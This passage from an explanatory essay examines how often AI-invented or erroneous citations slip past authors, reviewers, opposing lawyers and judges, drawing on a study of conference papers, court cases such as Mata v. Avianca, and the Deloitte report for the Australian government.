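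Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month searching by hand for the 2,530 flagged references. They found that 1,301 were real papers and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. The other 739 were invalid. The assistants found no trace of 603, and 136 were real papers cited with a wrong title or other errors.

At least one invalid reference appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07 per cent. The yearly share averaged 0.89 per cent from 2020 to 2024, ranging from 0.76 to 0.98 per cent, then rose to 1.61 per cent in 2025. About 235 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 had an invalid reference, roughly 105 more than expected at the earlier average rate.

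AI is a likely cause of the rise in untraceable references, but it can't explain all of them, since the rate was already close to 0.9 per cent before ChatGPT existed. Some of these references may be to internal papers that outsiders can't read. Xu, Qiu and colleagues note that the rise coincided with the spread of AI agents that write whole sections of a paper, but don't claim to have shown that the agents caused it.

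There are probably more invalid references than the study found. The researchers checked 400 references that the software had passed and found nothing wrong. But if one in 1,000 of all the passed references were invalid, a sample of 400 would still contain none about two-thirds of the time (0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67). At that rate, the software would have missed about 2,200 invalid references, three times as many as the study found. The software also compared only titles, so it would pass a reference to a real paper even if the paper's content were nothing like what the citing author claims.

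Some errors spread from paper to paper. Sixteen papers cited a well-known method called AugMix under the same wrong title, and Google Scholar lists 220 citations to that version. The researchers found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, returned the wrong title, so authors may have copied it from there. The mistake did little harm, because readers can still find the real paper, but no author or reviewer of the sixteen papers corrected it.

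### What authors and reviewers check

A researcher writing a paper has the first chance to catch an invalid reference, and peer reviewers have the next. Xu, Qiu and colleagues surveyed researchers about both roles and got 94 valid responses. They report that 41.5 per cent of authors copy reference details without checking them, but the survey asked whether people had ever done this with an entry from the internet. Of the 39 who said yes, 26 said "rarely" and 13 said "often".

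Sixty-five of 75 users said they always verify a reference from an AI tool, even if it looks perfect. The researchers think this conflicts with the admitted copying, and suspect that people exaggerated their diligence. That may be true, but the answers don't contradict each other, because someone can look up every reference that ChatGPT suggests and still trust the details that Google Scholar provides.

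Only 30 respondents answered the questions for reviewers. Seven said they check the reference list carefully, 18 skim it and five don't look at it. Half had rarely or never clicked a reference's link to see whether the paper exists. When reviewers looked at references, they most often wanted to know whether important related work was missing. Twenty-four had never suspected a submission of containing fake references.

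*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* reports interviews with 12 other reviewers that help explain this. They considered checking citations less important than judging whether the research was new. One said that a paper might have a hundred citations, but only three to five really mattered. Reviewers looked up citations such as the papers the authors compared their work with, and skipped background citations if the argument sounded reasonable.

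This is a sensible use of limited time, but it leaves plausible errors in place, especially in unfamiliar fields. One reviewer avoided strong criticism outside their own area, so even a reviewer who doubts a citation may not mention it.

Reviewers also get little instruction on checking citations. The researchers read the 2026 guidelines of six conferences and found that only one encouraged reviewers to look up citations, and it didn't specify how many. In a survey of 203 reviewers, 188 said they consult such guidelines, but only 14 of these had seen detailed instructions on verifying citations. About 3.5 per cent of those invited completed the survey, and they may care more about citations than most.

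The study also describes an older error that the title-matching software could not have found. In 1980, a short letter reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotic drugs and had no history of addiction. Other authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis by Leung and colleagues found that fewer than a fifth of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. The citations referred to a real source on the right topic, but omitting this condition changed what the finding meant for people taking opioids at home.

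### Invented cases in court filings

Opponents and judges can look up the earlier cases that lawyers cite. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented material. It had 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software, and covers the United States best because its court records are easier to get.

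Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court discussed the AI use more than in passing and found or implied that someone relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. He doesn't try to include every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

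The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. A passenger had sued the airline Avianca over an injury, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim. The passenger's lawyers had trouble finding federal cases through their limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT. Their reply cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations.

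The lawyers could have looked up the cases before filing, or when Avianca's lawyers and the court challenged them. Instead they stood by the cases and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them partly for defending the fake cases instead of correcting the record.

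Many of the people responsible are not lawyers. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that the 1,345 incidents one tracker had recorded by April 2026 involved 803 people representing themselves, 509 lawyers and 16 judges. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally attributes 64 of its 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that the figures don't show which group makes more errors.

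The number of cases may be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, according to Robert, and he mainly credits better AI tools. Earlier in the year, Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reported 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025, and described the problem as accelerating. Both can be right, since the count can rise from one year to the next and then fall within the year.

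But part of the decline may be due to a delay in finding cases. If the quarterly figures refer to the dates of the decisions, courts had decided 944 of the 2,334 cases before 2026 and 1,406 by the end of March. Adding half of the second quarter's cases would bring the total to about 1,620 by mid-May. Charlotin's page listed only 1,455 on 17 May, so he seems to have found well over a hundred of those cases later. The figure for the third quarter will probably rise too.

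### When the opponent does not check either

Opposing lawyers have a good reason to look for invented cases, since finding one can discredit the other side. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that they often do find them. Several recent cases got past them, however, and the judges found the errors:

- In *Noland*, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented citations. It refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, because its lawyers hadn't noticed the fake citations either (LawNext (2025) describes this as a first).
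- In *Dec v. Mullin*, a lawyer had copied citations to non-existent cases from an earlier brief. A federal appeal court criticized him in March 2026 and, more gently, the opposing lawyers who had missed them, according to EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026).
- In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, out-of-state lawyers on both sides drafted filings with invented citations, and local lawyers on both sides signed them. The judge removed every lawyer from the case, according to Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court*, an article from a legal software company.

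Lawyers may have ordinary reasons for not checking citations. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, points out that many citations support minor or uncontroversial points. Even with software that checks citations in bulk, a lawyer has to examine each apparent error, rule out a typing mistake and write up the result at the client's expense.

AI checkers don't remove the need for human checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search for the cases, caught 84.4 per cent of the errors. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of errors caught and the share of warnings that were right, was 55 per cent. This implies that only about 41 per cent of its warnings were right, so roughly six in ten were false alarms. Restricted access to legal databases also limited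 the agents, much as it had limited the lawyers in *Mata*.

Courts are putting more pressure on lawyers to check their opponents' citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports at least two cases in which judges refused to award fees or grant relief to lawyers who had missed fake citations. Even so, the judge may still be the last person who can find the error, and when a judge makes the mistake, it can end up in the ruling. Bloomberg Government reports that two US judges published faulty rulings after AI errors.

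### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited nonexistent academic papers and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, as Paoli (2025) describes in Fortune.

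Deloitte staff could have checked the references, and so could the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which commissioned and published the report. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the errors. A journalist sent the department a list of them, including references to works by the scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, according to correspondence the department released. The Australian Financial Review published the story on 22 August, seven weeks after the date of the report. Five days later, the journalist sent more questions about the report's case citations.

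The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) says the version of 26 September 2025 addressed "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". According to Malay Mail (2025), that version also disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter of apology on 14 October that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections.

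Deloitte said that its recommendations had not changed. Perhaps they rested on its tests of the system rather than the false references. But a reader of the July version couldn't have known which parts the references supported, and the case doesn't show whether anyone made a worse decision because of the false references.

News readers also depend on checks made before publication. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a newspaper's correction to an article that had attributed a remark to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre when it was actually an AI-generated summary of his views. Readers of the original article would have had little reason to doubt that he said it.

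### Why public cases do not give an error rate

We can't work out from these cases how often first readers miss errors, because nobody knows how many errors there were to begin with. A lawyer who finds an invented case in her draft deletes it and tells no one. If she files it and nobody notices, it doesn't appear in Charlotin's database either. The number of public cases is roughly

public cases = drafts with an invented citation × share that the first reader misses × share that someone later notices and reports

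Very different values can give the same total, as in this invented example:

| | Careful lawyers, weak later checks | Careless lawyers, strong later checks |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an invented citation | 1,000 | 50 |
| Caught before filing | 900 | 5 |
| Filed | 100 | 45 |
| Publicly exposed | 40 | 40 |
| Never noticed | 60 | 5 |

A researcher who saw only the 40 public cases could not tell whether lawyers had caught 90 per cent of the bad drafts or 10 per cent. The decline in Charlotin's count is ambiguous for the same reason. It could mean that AI tools invent fewer cases, that lawyers check more carefully, or that the remaining errors are harder to notice.

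Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares the known cases with roughly 200 million court filings, which gives a tiny rate. It also explains that this rate is too low because some errors go unnoticed and most of the filings may have involved no AI. The rate among filings written with a chatbot could still be high.

Comparisons between groups are just as uncertain. An analysis of 114 US cases involving lawyers, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, found that 90 per cent of the firms were solo practices or small firms. Small firms may use AI more carelessly, or large firms may make just as many mistakes in their drafts but have junior staff who remove them. Small firms may also file a large share of the documents.

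Some apparent AI errors also turn out to be human ones. In *Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group*, a brief had wrong citations and quotations attributed to the wrong cases, and people assumed AI was responsible. After months of investigation, the judge concluded that nobody had used generative AI and that a paralegal had been drafting the brief, Above the Law (2026) reports.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues avoid part of the problem because they examined every paper they could collect, including those that nobody had complained about. Their study can therefore estimate how many published papers contain an untraceable reference, but not how many such references authors and reviewers removed before publication. Suppose that AI caused the whole rise of 0.72 percentage points in 2025 and that the software found every invented reference. If 10 per cent of the papers had contained one in an early draft, authors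 and reviewers would have removed the invented references from about 93 per cent of those drafts (1 − 0.72/10). If only 1 per cent had, the figure would be 28 per cent.

People also keep quiet about errors in published papers. When the survey asked researchers what they do about a suspicious reference in a published paper, 48 of 108 answers were to ignore it or to verify it privately and take no action. A reader who does this might catch the error but leave other readers unaware of it.

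### Did the first reader fail, or did a later reader filter?

In *Mata*, two lawyers submitted fake cases, but later readers, the airline's lawyers and the court, challenged them before the fake cases could decide anything. The case was therefore both a failure and a success, and the disagreement is about how far we can rely on later readers in general. A list of exposed errors makes them look more reliable than they are, because it includes only errors that someone noticed.

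Strong evidence shows that first readers sometimes fail to check sources, even when the stakes are high and professional rules require them to check. But it doesn't show that they usually fail. Later readers also have a mixed record. Opposing counsel caught the errors in *Mata* but missed them in *Noland* and *Dec*, where the courts found them. An outside academic caught the errors in Deloitte's report after the department had published it. Reviewers missed the invalid references in conference papers, and some stayed in the literature for years until a research team looked for them with software.

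Later checks probably work best in court because an opponent benefits from finding an error, a judge can punish it, and both can look up whether a case exists. Even in court, they may mainly catch errors that are easy to spot. Of 3,609 errors in court cases analyzed by the company LawDistrict, 53 per cent were invented cases and 26 per cent were misrepresentations of real ones, according to Legal Reader. In tests of reports by AI tools that search the web, relevant pages that don't support the claim are much more common than dead links. The difference may come from the kind of AI that people used, or from opponents and judges noticing invented cases more often than subtle misreadings.

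An opponent in court can challenge an error before the judge rules, whereas people could read and use the Deloitte report for weeks before anyone publicly questioned it. The housing association's situation is closer to that of the report's readers. Nobody is looking for mistakes in its heat pump budget, and it may discover a wrong grant limit only when the agency rejects its application.

### Why each reader may rely on another

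Readers usually can't tell from a text who has checked it. The heat pump report looks the same whether the employee opened all sixty sources or none, so her manager has to guess. If the manager assumes she checked it, another check seems wasteful. Checking the grant limit was worth £50 when one claim in ten was wrong, but if the manager thinks the employee's check has cut the error rate to 0.1 per cent, the same check seems worth only 50p, less than the £2 it costs.

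The employee may likewise expect her manager to look closely at any figure that goes into the budget, which makes an error seem less likely to cause a loss. Not checking is reasonable for either of them if the other checks. If neither does, the wrong limit goes into the budget and both appear to have approved it.

Adding readers can help less than we might expect if each relies on the others to catch errors. If three people each catch half of the errors independently, one error in eight gets through (0.5³ = 0.125). If relying on each other means that each catches only 20 per cent, about 51 per cent get through (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), slightly more than if one person checked alone and caught half. Even more could get through if all three tend to miss the same errors.

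In research, reviewers seem to rely on authors to check references more than authors rely on reviewers. Of the 94 people whom Xu, Qiu and colleagues surveyed, 86 said that authors are primarily responsible for making sure references are genuine, and only three said reviewers are. About three-quarters thought that peer review was ineffective or not very effective at catching errors in references, so when authors skip checks, it is probably not because they expect reviewers to do them. One reviewer told the interviewers: "I see checking the literature as primarily the author's responsibility." People who read the published paper may then assume that the reviewers checked it.

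Copying makes this worse because repetition can look like confirmation. A lawyer who finds a case in an earlier brief may assume that the brief's author, the opposing lawyer and the judge all looked it up. Someone who finds the same grant limit in a budget, a board paper and a funding application may think three sources independently confirm it, when all three figures came from one sentence in an AI report.

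The employee could prevent some of this by telling her manager exactly what she checked. It would take her a minute to write, "I compared the eight grant figures with the agency's website and did not check anything else." The manager would then know that nobody had checked the rule about certified installers.
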